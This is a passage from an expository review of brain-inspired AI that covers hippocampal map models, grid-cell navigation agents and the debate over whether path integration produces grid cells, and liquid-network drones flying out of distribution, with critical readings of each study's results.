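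Early in training, the machine needed many visits to a node before it could predict the object there. After enough worlds, it predicted the object correctly on the second visit, even when it arrived along a link it had never used. On the grids, this took 200 to 300 worlds of 2,000 to 5,000 steps each. Whittington and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and don't give single figures. The curves follow the share of nodes visited rather than the share of links used, as they would for an agent that remembers the object at every node it has visited.

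An earlier model, from two years before, had shown the same ability less convincingly. In *Generalisation of structural knowledge in the hippocampal-entorhinal system*, Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2018) found that the model's predictions for unused links were "considerably better than chance", where chance was 2%. They described it as a teaching example and did not expect stellar performance from it.

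The node agent and the edge agent are idealised calculations, not trained networks. Comparing the machine with them shows that it had learned the layout, but not whether an LSTM or a transformer with the same training would have learned it too. Whittington and colleagues do report the effects of some smaller design choices. Using remembered objects to correct the location code greatly sped up learning, and arranging the memory so that large-scale patterns settle before small ones made learning faster without changing the final accuracy.

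### What was new in a new world

Each world had a new arrangement of objects but kept the same graph rules. For example, a step north followed by a step south led back to the starting point in every grid.

The objects were not new either. All the worlds drew on the same 45, and the machine cannot represent a 46th, because it encodes each object as a pair of active units out of ten, which allows exactly 45 pairs. By contrast, the ESBN had to apply its rules to characters that were not in its training data. The grids also came from a fixed set of sizes, so the tests do not show whether a machine trained on worlds 11 nodes wide would work on one 50 nodes wide.

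Each new world was therefore another random draw from the source of the training worlds. By the strict definition this is an in-distribution test, with whole worlds as the examples. The test is still demanding, because a square world of 64 nodes can hold more than 10¹⁰⁵ arrangements of 45 objects, far too many for the machine to have memorised. It had to learn something that holds across arrangements. But it did so after training on hundreds of worlds that differed only in arrangement and size, which comes close to showing a learner what to keep and what to discard.

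### Do brains reuse their maps?

When a rat moves to a new room, the locations where its place cells fire seem to shuffle at random. But if each place cell combines a grid code with local sights and smells, as the theory proposes, it should fire in the new room at a spot where the same grid cells are active. Because the grid pattern repeats, that spot can be far from the old one, which makes the relationship hard to see by eye.

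Whittington and colleagues checked this in recordings from two earlier experiments, one with rats and one with mice, in which each animal explored two environments. For each pair of a place cell and a grid cell, they measured how active the grid cell was at the spot where the place cell fired most, then compared the values from the two environments. The correlation was 0.32 over 115 pairs in the rats and 0.27 over 64 pairs in the mice, both above chance. The correlation for the machine's units was 0.31.

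In people, there is better evidence for a reusable code for grid-like layouts than for one that covers any kind of structure. In *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues showed volunteers sequences of pictures whose order followed a hidden graph. Two of the graphs were hexagonal grids of different sizes with different pictures, and patterns of entorhinal activity carried over from one to the other. The other two graphs consisted of clusters, like groups of friends, and they found no clear evidence that the patterns carried over between these. They suggest that shortcomings of the experiment may explain the difference.

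### The transformer version

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, retrieves information much as the ESBN's memory does. It compares a query for the current item with the keys of earlier items and returns a weighted average of those items' values. The loop example already has almost this form, with the location codes as queries and keys and the objects as values. The scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, and a softmax puts 78% of the weight on the banana.

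*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021) works out this correspondence and turns the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine into a transformer. Keys and queries come only from the location code, and values only from the objects. The ESBN does the reverse, matching on appearance and retrieving a role.

The other change concerns position. An ordinary transformer tags each item with its place in the sequence, so the banana at the start of the loop and the banana at the end would carry the unrelated tags 1 and 5. The modified transformer updates its tag with each action, as the machine updates g, so both bananas carry the same tag. With these recurrent position codes, the transformer also developed units that resemble grid cells and place cells.

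The transformer version learned much faster than the original machine, though the researchers say they "cannot claim this to be a fair comparison". James Whittington said in Quanta Magazine (2022) that the equivalence makes the group's models "perform much better" and easier to train. The improvement came from replacing the part closest to biology, a Hebbian memory that settles into a stored pattern over several rounds, with attention, a standard engineering component designed without the brain in mind. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that attention and the hippocampus are analogous in what they do, not in how they are built.

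This replacement keeps two parts of the original proposal, the separation of location from content and a position code that actions update. Updating position this way is path integration, which navigators practised as dead reckoning long before grid cells were discovered. Neuroscience led the researchers to combine the two parts, but the combination works without any of the biological machinery.

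A general-purpose network may not need the separation to be built in. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small three-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type to find a hidden reward in 5-by-5 grid worlds. For each world, the network received a record of random exploration that listed each place, the action taken, the next place and any reward. Ten random numbers represented each place, and the test worlds used sets of numbers the network had never received. In this respect, the test was harder than the one with 45 reused objects.

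The transformer performed almost as well as possible after a single encounter with the reward in a new world. When the record showed only a roundabout path, it found a shorter one in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices, and the shorter path often went through places missing from the record. Its internal representations of different worlds also lined up, so training had produced something like a shared map.

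The comparison has limits. Every square world had the same 5 by 5 layout, and Fang and Rajan analysed the best of five trained networks. The transformer's lead mostly reflects its earlier training, because the standard reinforcement-learning methods it was compared with learned each world from scratch. Nobody ran the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine on the same task, and its built-in separation might still reduce the number of training worlds a network needs. The result does show that a network can learn a reusable map by training on many worlds that share a layout, without a component designed to hold one.

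### Does the machine relearn its maps?

When two worlds share a layout, the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine can reuse its map. The slow weights, which hold the map, carry over unchanged, and the machine only has to record again which object is where. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) write in *Structure Abstraction and Generalization in a Hippocampal-Entorhinal Inspired World Model* that the machine has to relearn its abstract maps across environments, which is wrong for worlds that share a layout but fairer when the layout changes. The actions came in a different format for grids, rankings and family trees, so a machine trained on grids would need new training before it could handle family trees.

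Zhang and colleagues make a stronger, related point that the machine depends on labelled actions. Someone has to supply a label such as "north" or "sibling" at every step, and each object arrives as a ready-made symbol, whereas camera images come without such labels or symbols.

Zhang and colleagues find similar gaps in two other models of the same brain circuit. Clone-structured cognitive graphs, which George and colleagues introduced in 2021, give each observation several hidden copies and learn which copy follows which from sequences of observations. They can therefore tell two identical corridors apart if different rooms lead to them. They need no assumption about the layout, but they work only with separate, countable observations. Vector-HaSH, which Chandra and colleagues published in 2025, stores memories by attaching them to a scaffold of grid-cell states. According to Zhang and colleagues,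 it learns the movements between these states by memorising a whole sequence, so it doesn't extract a movement that it could reuse elsewhere.

### Learning movements from video

To fill these gaps, Zhang and colleagues built a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. A pretrained image encoder turns each video frame into numbers. A "hippocampal" layer expands these into a detailed description of the scene, and an "entorhinal" layer compresses that description into 4,096 numbers, which serve as the location code. Another component reduces the difference between the entorhinal codes of two successive frames to 2,048 numbers, which describe the change and replace the labelled action. To produce the next frame, the network uses these numbers and the current code to compute how much each of the 4,096 numbers should change, then decodes the updated code into an image.

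Zhang and colleagues trained the network on about 220,000 clips of people handling everyday objects, without any labels for the actions. They then tested it on new clips of the same kind, photographs of unfamiliar objects turning by random angles, and a simulated robot kitchen. They compared it with LAPA, Moto and a component of AdaWorld, which also infer actions from unlabelled video. An ablation kept the pretrained encoder but removed both brain-inspired layers, leaving an ordinary network to predict the next frame's code. The table shows how different the generated images looked from the real ones, measured by LPIPS (lower is better).

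| Test | LAPA | Moto | AdaWorld | Without brain-inspired layers | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity, next frame | 0.357 | 0.301 | 0.295 | 0.313 | 0.274 |
| Human activity, eight steps | 0.448 | 0.480 | 0.448 | 0.378 | 0.356 |
| Unfamiliar objects, next frame | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.312 | not reported | 0.226 |
| Unfamiliar objects, eight steps | 0.385 | 0.473 | 0.415 | not reported | 0.270 |
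| Robot kitchen, next frame | 0.389 | failed | failed | 0.385 | 0.253 |
| Robot kitchen, eight steps | 0.529 | failed | failed | 0.445 | 0.426 |

The full model has the best score in every row. Moto and AdaWorld failed in the kitchen because they mostly repeated the previous frame. On a second measure, which compares local image structure, AdaWorld was slightly ahead for the next frame of human activity, with 0.763 against 0.752.

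The ablation shows that the brain-inspired layers' share of the lead varies. For the next frame in the kitchen, they account for nearly all of it, because the model without them does no better than LAPA. Over eight steps, most of the lead remains without them. On human activity, where a lower score is better, the best rival scores 0.448, the model without the layers 0.378, and the full model 0.356. The difference between the last two scores is not much larger than the reported spread of about 0.016. The rest of the lead must come from other design choices, such as the pretrained encoder.

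These scores measure how well the network can redraw a frame from the previous one and a compressed description of the change between them. They do not measure forecasting, because the network computes that change from the real next frame. The description is also not very compressed, at half the size of the entorhinal code. When Zhang and colleagues halved the description to 1,024 numbers, the images got worse, and with stronger compression the model often just copied the previous frame.

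A better test of the separation between map and content is to take the changes from one video and apply them to another object. The network could use the rotation of a yellow apple to turn a red one. The red apple kept its own texture at first but grew unnaturally bright over several steps. Zhang and colleagues scored such transfers by how much more the result resembled the target object than the source object. Over eight steps, the full model scored 2.48. It scored 1.80 without the brain-inspired layers, and 1.54 with the hippocampal layer but not the entorhinal one. The separate compressed code therefore seems to help the network transfer one object's movement without its appearance.

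The model's "attractor" is weaker evidence for borrowing from the brain. In a continuous attractor network, a popular model of grid cells, a bump of activity stays in place on a ring of neurons until an input moves it. Zhang and colleagues keep only the bump's position, one number for each ring, and add the predicted shift to it. Their ablation replaced this with an ordinary network that predicted the whole next code. On transfer to unfamiliar objects, this network scored 1.86 against the full model's 2.48, although they write that it "fails completely". The two were almost equal in local image structure, at 0.888 and 0.891. The ablation also removed the ring-like code and the prediction of shifts at once. Predicting changes is a common engineering technique, and an ordinary network that did so might have closed the gap.

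The network did better in the realistic kitchen than in two less realistic simulations, of pushing blocks and pushing a T-shaped piece. Its errors build up over long sequences, as they do in path integration, unless real frames arrive to correct them. Scenes in which several things move independently remain a major difficulty, because the model has a single code for the whole scene.

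## Navigation agents with grid-like units

The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine predicts what an agent will find at the next place, but it doesn't choose where the agent goes. *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learned to find goals in simulated mazes. The researchers first trained a network on path integration and found that some of its units resembled grid cells. They then connected the network to the agent, which beat the comparison agents in mazes it had never visited and took shortcuts as soon as they opened.

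The work claims both that grid cells emerge by themselves when a network learns path integration and that a grid code improves navigation in new places. Either claim could be true without the other, though later arguments have often treated them as one. A designer can build in a grid code by hand, as Mondal and colleagues did for analogies, and a network could develop grid-like units that it hardly uses.

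### Learning to keep track of position

The first network tracked a simulated rat moving around a square arena 2.2 metres wide. At each moment it received the rat's speed and rate of turning, which an LSTM of 128 units combined with its memory of earlier movements. The LSTM fed a layer of 512 units, which fed the outputs.

Banino and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular way, rather than to output coordinates. They computed the place cells' activity from the rat's true position. During training, dropout silenced a random half of the 512 units at every step.

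After a 15-second walk, the trained network's estimate of the rat's position was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 for an untrained network. Of the 512 units, 129 (25%) had grid-like firing maps. A unit counted as grid-like if its gridness score was higher than that of 95% of maps with shuffled firing fields. The score measures how well a map matches itself after a turn of 60 degrees. The spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres, each about 1.5 times the one before, a ratio within the range for rodents. Across 100 retrained networks, 23% of the units were grid-like on average. Without dropout or a similar constraint, no grid-like units appeared.

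### From a position code to a route

The agent had three parts. A vision network estimated place-cell and head-direction activity from the camera image. The path-integration network received noisy velocity signals and, 5% of the time, the vision network's estimate, much as an animal occasionally checks its position against a landmark. A controller chose movements based on image features, the last reward and action, and the activity of the 512-unit layer, both current and from the last time the agent reached the goal. The controller learned from rewards, while the other two parts learned from the true positions.

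Storing the goal's code is useful because the agent can find its distance to the goal by comparing that code with the code for its own position. In the corridor with modules of 30 and 50 centimetres, a goal at 130 centimetres has the readings 10 and 30, and an agent at 60 centimetres has the readings 0 and 10. The differences are 10 and 20, and the only distance below 150 centimetres that fits both is 70. Any two places 70 centimetres apart give the same differences, so a controller that has learned this rule can apply it in parts of the corridor where the agent has never been.

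Banino and colleagues tested whether the controller used the stored code in this way by replacing it with the code for a random place in the arena. The agent went straight to that place and circled there, looking for a goal that was not there. An agent trained without the stored code scored only as well as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent.

### New mazes and newly opened doors

The main tests used mazes of several rooms. Every episode had a new layout, new wall textures and a new goal location. The agent earned 10 points each time it reached the goal, then started again from a random place. In a harder version, doors opened or closed at random after each success.

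Banino and colleagues compared the agent with two others. The place-cell agent's controller received the exact activity of the simulated place and head-direction cells for both the current position and the goal. The plain agent learned from images and rewards alone. The table gives the average scores they reported over 100 episodes (20 for the human player).

| Test | Grid agent | Place-cell agent | Plain agent | Professional human player |
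|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes of several rooms | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261.0 |
| The same with changing doors | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Larger mazes with changing doors | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | – |
| Five-corridor shortcut maze | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 | – |

The human player practised for only ten episodes, or 15 minutes, in each environment, while each agent trained for a billion steps, equivalent to about 190 days of play.

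The mazes in the first two rows were new but came from the same generator as the training mazes, so this is strictly an in-distribution test, as it was for the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine. The larger mazes are a stronger test, because they were 17 units long instead of 11 and Banino and colleagues did no further training on them. The grid agent still did best, but its score fell from nearly six times the plain agent's to 1.7 times. Episodes in the larger mazes also lasted 210 seconds instead of 90, so the scores in that row are not comparable with those above it.

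The shortcut tests copied experiments on rats. The five-corridor maze is a version of one Edward Tolman used, in which only one door is open until the animal first reaches the goal. Afterwards, all five are open, and some lead there more directly. The grid agent reliably switched to the shorter routes, while the comparison agents did not. No agent had trained in this maze, but all had trained in mazes where doors opened and closed, so newly opened doors were familiar.

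In the second shortcut maze, the shortest corridor stayed shut at both ends throughout training, so no agent ever saw inside it. When the doors opened, the grid agent went through this corridor and the others kept to the longer route. The grid and place-cell agents had performed about equally well while the corridor was shut, so their different routes are good evidence that they generalise differently.

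### What the grid-like units contributed

The plain agent had no position signal, so its low scores show only that having one helps. The place-cell agent is a better comparison because it had perfect information about its position and still did worse than the grid-cell agent. Banino and colleagues favour the explanation that two distant places activate entirely different place cells, so comparing their codes gives neither the distance nor the direction between them.

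Another comparison agent used the same path-integration network, but its controller received the network's place-cell and head-direction outputs instead of the 512-unit layer. It also did substantially worse, so the format of the position signal matters. But only 21% of the units in that layer were grid-like in the agent, and these comparisons test the whole layer, so they don't show how much the grid-like units contributed.

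Silencing units is a more direct test. Banino and colleagues trained an agent while randomly silencing 20% of the stored goal code, so that it could cope with gaps. When they then silenced the most grid-like quarter of the units in that code, the agent scored 126.1. It scored 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter, and 151.7 when they silenced units with patchy but not grid-like firing. The grid-like units therefore mattered more than the others, but silencing them lowered the score by only about 17% compared with silencing a random quarter. Banino and colleagues suggest that the effect was modest because the agent had learned to work with an incomplete code, an opportunity that animals with brain lesions do not usually get.

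None of the comparison agents received its own position and the goal's as plain coordinates. Subtracting one pair from the other gives the distance and direction to the goal at any range. Without that comparison, the scores show that the learned code was better than place cells, but not that a grid code was necessary. Other groups could not simply rerun the agents, because Banino and colleagues did not release their source code, which relied on proprietary components.

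### Which targets make grids appear

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the claim that path integration by itself produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks on the task in the same 2.2-metre arena, varying the type of network, the type of unit, the training method and the way target positions were encoded. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold. Most of the networks learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few had any grid-like units.

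Whether grid cells appeared depended on what the networks were trained to output. They appeared only when each target was a bump surrounded by a shallow trough, and only for some versions of that shape. They did not appear when the targets were coordinates, whether as x and y or as an angle and a distance, or when the targets were simulated place cells whose activity was a simple bump.

A theory by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, explains why. Any spatial pattern is a sum of waves, and training favours the waves that are strongest in the targets. For a simple bump of width σ, the strength of a wave of frequency k is proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2). This is highest at k = 0, which is a flat pattern with no repetition. To make the trough, the designer subtracts a second bump, for example one that is twice as wide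 and has the same total activity. The strength is then proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²),

which is zero at k = 0 and highest at k ≈ 0.96/σ. That wave repeats every 6.5σ, or every 78 centimetres for a bump 12 centimetres wide, the width that Schaeffer and colleagues used in their best grid-forming networks. Waves of this length running in different directions add up to a lattice. The theory also requires that units cannot have negative activity, which makes the lattice triangular instead of square.

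If the two bumps have the same height instead of the same total, the wider one has the larger total, and the flat pattern is strongest again. Networks trained on such targets formed no grids. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several earlier papers had described targets with equal heights, although the papers' code used equal totals.

Even with suitable targets, modest changes to the width of the bump could remove the grids. In one search of 1,086 networks with targets close to the successful ones, only one network did better than the standard recipe, and two others with the same settings but different random starting weights did not. Each network also formed grids of only one spacing, whereas animals have several. The width of the target bump determined the spacing, as the calculation above suggests, so the model does not predict the spacing found in rodents.

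Real place cells do not have the trough, their firing fields vary in size, and many fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets several bumps of varying size, the networks estimated position just as accurately, but the grids disappeared.

Training a network on path integration alone therefore does not produce grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the designers had in effect built the pattern into the training target, and that such models would probably not have predicted grid cells if physiologists hadn't already discovered them. Their experiments were on trained networks, so they do not rule out a link between grid cells and path integration in animals.

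### The reply and the 2026 review

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results agreed with their theory, because triangular grids emerge robustly when the theory predicts them but not otherwise. The critics, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that grids almost never appear unless researchers insert them through mechanisms unrelated to path integration.

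Both sides thus accept that the form of the target matters, and much of the argument is about whether that form is a reasonable assumption or builds in the answer. They also disagree about how reliably grids form. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that most of their networks failed to form grids even with targets that met the theory's conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the word "robustly".

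The two sides agree more about Banino's network, which used simple bumps and relied on dropout. Sorscher's group had itself argued that the network's grid-like units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Smoothing noise leaves blobs at roughly regular distances, and some of these patterns pass a gridness test by chance.

In a January 2026 review that covers the dispute, Dorrell and Whittington, who have both proposed models of grid cells, do not fully side with either camp. They consider the need for fine-tuning interesting but "clearly not fatal since the brain could simply use these parameters". They consider the trough a more serious problem, because it fits real place cells less well than a simple bump does and there is no evidence for the link between place and grid cells that the theory needs.

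They still conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells when they have to integrate a path, encode position accurately and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. This is weaker than the claim that grid cells emerge from the task alone. The critics have provided some of the evidence for the weaker claim. Schaeffer and others later trained a network that developed grids of several spacings with the help of additional objectives, including one that keeps the codes for different places apart. Dorrell and Whittington also cite an experiment in which removing a receptor from brain regions near the hippocampus disrupted the grid cells of mice and impaired their path integration but left other spatial cells intact.

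Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, show mathematically that path integration with bounded activity requires a code that wraps around in two directions, like a video-game screen where a character leaving on the right returns on the left. The triangular firing pattern does not follow from this requirement. In a network with the wrap-around built in, the triangular pattern appeared only when the code had an intermediate size, and otherwise the patterns were diffuse or square. For a designer, this suggests that the wrap-around code is more likely to be necessary than the triangular pattern.

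A network may also develop grid cells without using them. According to Dorrell and Whittington, two groups found that some trained networks could still path-integrate without their grid cells. These networks relied on units with striped firing patterns, and the grids seem to have been a by-product of the target code.

### Grid codes in later navigation tests

More recent studies test the second claim by giving the agent a grid code from the start. In *EDEN* (Walczak, Aalishah and colleagues, 2025), a system from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, the controller receives input from 72 simulated grid cells, computed with a formula like the one Mondal and colleagues used. The researchers compared this input with plain coordinates, raw camera images and the output of YOLO, an object detector that located the goal in the image. The agents learned to reach a goal in an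 open room and in one where a wall blocked the way, in two simulators.

In the simpler simulator, MiniWorld, EDEN did best in the room with the wall. The agent with coordinates never reached the goal there, and the one with YOLO only turned on the spot. In the more realistic simulator, Gazebo, all the agents also had a laser range sensor and a controller with memory. The YOLO agent learned fastest and most steadily there, and EDEN reached a comparable success rate after a million steps. EDEN succeeded in more than 94% of episodes in every setting.

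Plain coordinates failed even though they contain all the information the agent needed. A likely reason is that a small network learns different actions for different places more easily when the input spreads position over many varied signals. Other codes do that too, and Walczak and colleagues did not compare the grid code with, for example, sine waves of several wavelengths.

EDEN also had an advantage over the camera-based agents because its controller learned with grid activity computed from the agent's true position. Walczak and colleagues only later trained a network to estimate that activity from movement and vision. The goal and layout of each room stayed the same in training and testing, and only the starting position changed, so the results concern learning a known room. Walczak and colleagues leave navigation in unfamiliar places without retraining to future work.

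Grid-like units may also help an agent tell apart places that look alike. In *The Role of Grid Cells in Reducing Spatial Aliasing*, Johnson, Ghizawi and Minai (2026) simulated a robot whose place cells learned from its distances to the surrounding walls. In a room that a cross-shaped wall divides into four matching quarters, such cells respond at the corresponding spot in each quarter. The researchers then added 400 grid cells, whose repeating patterns had several orientations, so that the combination of active cells rarely recurred.

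The average similarity between place-cell activity at distant locations, where lower is better, fell from 42.4 to 0.3 ten-thousandths in the room with the cross, from 38.9 to 1.3 in a maze and from 5.7 to 0.3 in an open room. These are reductions of 94% to 99%, averaged over five trials in each condition.

Large reductions are unsurprising, however, because Johnson and colleagues computed the grid cells from the robot's exact position, and any signal that contains the position can separate two places that look the same. Grid cells that relied on path integration would drift, and the ambiguous walls would do little to correct them. The robot only explored the rooms, so the experiment did not test whether the clearer code would help it find a goal.

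## Worm-inspired liquid networks flying drones in unfamiliar surroundings

The agents with grid-like units had to work out where they were. A drone flying towards a chair that its camera can already see doesn't have to, but it must still recognise the chair and steer towards it when the background and light differ from those in its training flights. A group based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has worked on this problem with ideas from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose nervous system has about 300 neurons and is far simpler than a rat's. The group borrowed a description of how such neurons respond over time and a pattern for connecting them.

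### A neuron that changes speed

The neuron model comes from Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*. The activity x of each neuron changes over time according to

dx/dt = −x/τ + f · (A − x).

The first term makes the activity decay at a rate set by τ. The second pulls it towards a fixed value A. The strength of the pull, f, depends on the network's current input and on the activity of the neurons connected to this one. Training sets τ, A and the weights inside f.

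If τ is 1 second and A is 1, a weak input that makes f equal to 0.25 moves the neuron towards 0.2 with a time constant of 0.8 seconds, the time it takes to cover about 63% of the distance. A strong input that makes f equal to 4 moves it towards 0.8 with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. The stronger input therefore raises the neuron's target and moves the neuron towards it faster. In an older type of continuous-time network, the leak has the same time constant whatever the input. Hasani and colleagues call their version a liquid time-constant network (LTC) because the time constant varies.

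The equation resembles textbook models of nerve cells that leak charge and receive current through synapses, although Hasani and colleagues describe the link to biology as loose. They proved that each unit's activity and time constant stay within fixed limits however large the input becomes. These limits help when a camera sends an extreme image, but they can't by themselves explain an advantage over an LSTM, whose outputs are also bounded.

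A computer has to solve the LTC equation in many small steps. A later version, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), replaces these steps with a single formula:

x(t) = σ(−f t) · g + [1 − σ(−f t)] · h.

Here g and h are the outputs of two trained layers, t is the time since the last input, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The activity starts as an equal mix of g and h, and f controls how quickly the mix shifts. If f is 2 per second, the mix after one second is 12% g and 88% h. The CfC is faster to run but less closely modelled on the worm, since its gated blend of two learned values is close to what an LSTM does.

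The wiring pattern, called a neural circuit policy (NCP), has four layers with few connections between them. The designers named these layers sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons, but the pattern does not reproduce the worm's actual connections. In the drone experiments, a random seed determined the connections, and the tuning procedure could vary that seed along with other settings.

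### Flights to a red chair

Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) ran the main test in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. A human pilot flew a drone through a wood towards five targets, including a red camping chair, and the networks learned to output the pilot's velocity commands from the camera images. All the networks began with convolutional layers of the same design, which turned each image into 128 numbers, but they differed in the part that made decisions.

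Chahine and colleagues also widened the training data by randomly altering the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of the images and adding noise. They made artificial approach flights by cropping a still image more and more tightly around the target, which enlarged the training set more than 2.5 times. The final stage of training used only the chair.

In the tests, the drone started about 10 metres from the chair. It had to get within 2 metres and keep the chair in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. Six networks each made 40 flights in each of four places, 960 flights in all. The places were the wood used for training, another part of the same woodland, a campus lawn with buildings in view, and a brick patio with other chairs as distractions, some of them red. The table gives the percentage of successful flights.

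| Network | Training wood | Nearby wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC with worm-like wiring | 85 | 95 | 90 | 67.5 |
| NCP with LTC neurons | 100 | 95 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| LSTM | 82.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| GRU-ODE | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Temporal convolution | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE also use differential equations, but not the same ones as liquid networks. The temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the sequence of images, never learned the task properly.

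On the patio, the CfC succeeded in 27 flights and the LSTM in 11, a larger difference than chance variation between flights would explain. But on the lawn, the LSTM beat the NCP by two flights. Chahine and colleagues conclude that only liquid networks, in both forms, are this robust, but the lawn result supports that only for the CfC. A success rate from 40 flights is also uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points either way. Each row describes one trained network, so the flights do not show how much the results would vary if the same design were trained again.

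The lawn and the patio were new, but the season was not, because the training images covered summer, autumn and winter. In another test, the drone started 20 or 30 metres from the chair, farther than in training. This is a form of extrapolation, since the chair starts out smaller in the image. From 20 metres, the CfC succeeded in nine flights out of ten, the NCP in five and the LSTM in none. From 30 metres, the CfC succeeded twice and the NCP once.

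In another test on the lawn, turning the chair on its side or upside down halved the LSTM's success rate but lowered the CfC's by only about 10%. Hiding half the chair behind a black curtain reduced the LSTM's rate by 60% and the CfC's by 30%, while the NCP's did not fall. When the chair moved from point to point around a figure of eight, the CfC followed it to 8.8 points on average and the LSTM to 5.8, excluding flights in which the drone never began to follow.

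In a longer task, the drone had to visit three chairs in turn among distracting objects. The CfC succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts (70%), and the LSTM in 30%. The networks did not have to learn the sequence, because a hand-written program detected when a chair was close, flew the drone upwards so that the chair left the picture, and then returned control to the network.

Chahine and colleagues also altered recorded images and calculated how far each network's commands would have carried the drone off course. The CfC strayed least under added noise and under changes of brightness, contrast and saturation, the same kinds of change that the training data included. The LSTM was among the most stable of the other networks in this test but did poorly on the patio, so stability under altered images was a weak predictor of success in a new place.

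### Does the network learn the causes?

Chahine and colleagues attribute the results to causal structure. In their account, a network that has learned the task flies forward because the chair is ahead. A network that has picked up a coincidence might instead fly forward because the previous images showed forward motion, or because of something in the background. They found that widening the training data stopped almost all the networks from relying on the first kind of coincidence, and they believe liquid networks are better at avoiding the second.

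Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021) provide theoretical support in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, where they conclude that an LTC is a dynamic causal model. Neuroscientists use these models to estimate from brain scans how brain regions influence one another. The models have separate coefficients for the direct effect of an outside input and for the way an input changes the connections between regions. Vorbach and colleagues base their conclusion on a proof that the LTC equation has a unique solution and that its weights determine both kinds of coefficient.

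The proof shows that inputs can affect the network in two ways, which is less than the word "causal" suggests. It does not show that training will make the network respond to the chair instead of the background. An ordinary continuous-time network also meets the proof's conditions. If its activity follows dx/dt = −x/τ + tanh(wx + uI + b), where I is the input, the solution is unique and both coefficients are generally nonzero. Vorbach and colleagues contrast LTCs with a neural differential equation that receives no input, but every network in the flight tests received images. They also acknowledge that they have no comparable theory for LSTMs, so the proof does not show that LSTMs lack the property.

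The other evidence is a set of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that produced the strongest responses in the convolutional layers. The liquid networks' maps highlighted the chair from the start of a flight, while those of other networks were more diffuse. The maps were accurate enough that the hand-written program in the three-chair task used them to judge when the drone had arrived.

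But the maps cover only the layers that process the image, not the part of the network that decides what to do. In one example from Chahine and colleagues, the LSTM's convolutional layers found the chair and the drone still flew away from it, so a bright patch on the chair does not show that the chair controls the flight. Widening the training data also improved the maps of every network. The tests with other red chairs are better evidence, because they changed what was in the scene and recorded what the drone did. They show that the liquid networks relied on more specific features of the target, which is useful to know even without a theory of causation.

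### Wiring, equation, size or training

Both liquid networks in the main experiment had the sparse, worm-like wiring and none of the baselines did, so the gain could come from the wiring, the liquid equation or both together. Chahine and colleagues did not fly the two networks needed to separate these explanations, a fully connected CfC and an LSTM with the sparse wiring. Their results do suggest that using differential equations is not enough, since ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE did worse than the LSTM in nearly every test location. Staying closer to biology did not help either, since outside the woods the CfC beat the NCP, whose neurons follow the original equation.

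The NCP's small size could also explain its advantage, since a small network has less capacity to memorise a small training set. Vorbach and colleagues controlled for this in earlier simulated flights by giving all the networks similar numbers of trainable weights. The NCP had the highest success rate in eight of ten conditions, with 50 attempts in each. In a task with several markers to follow, it succeeded in 30% of attempts and no other network in more than 4%. It did worse than another continuous-time network when flying to a fixed target in light rain, and worse than the LSTM when chasing a moving target in fog. Its success rate with the fixed target was higher in heavy rain (60%) than in clear weather (48%), so differences of about ten points are probably due to chance.

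The same simulations show why low error on recorded flights is a poor test of how well a network flies. Most of the networks imitated the recorded commands about equally well, but in flight each command changes the next image, so small errors build up.

*Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (Quach, Chahine and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence about training. In this follow-up, the same laboratory trained networks entirely in a simulated copy of an indoor room. The drone had to fly to a coloured target, then turn left if it was red or right if it was blue. On a real lawn, the best CfC succeeded in half of its 40 flights and the LSTM in none. The LSTM had about 25 times as many weights, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

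Quach and colleagues also trained three copies of the same CfC on the same flights, changing only how often they sampled the images. They tested the copies on a simulated course with up to 100 targets, where the drone received 3 images a second. The copy trained on 3 images a second reached 83.4 targets on average, the copy trained on irregularly spaced images reached 56.1, and the copy trained on 9 images a second reached 2.3. The LSTM reached 1.4, so the mismatch between 9 images a second in training and 3 in the test removed almost all of the CfC's advantage over it.

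| Network and training images | Simulated room, first target | Real room |
|---|---|---|
| CfC, irregular intervals | 96% | 75% |
| CfC, 3 a second | 79% | 55% |
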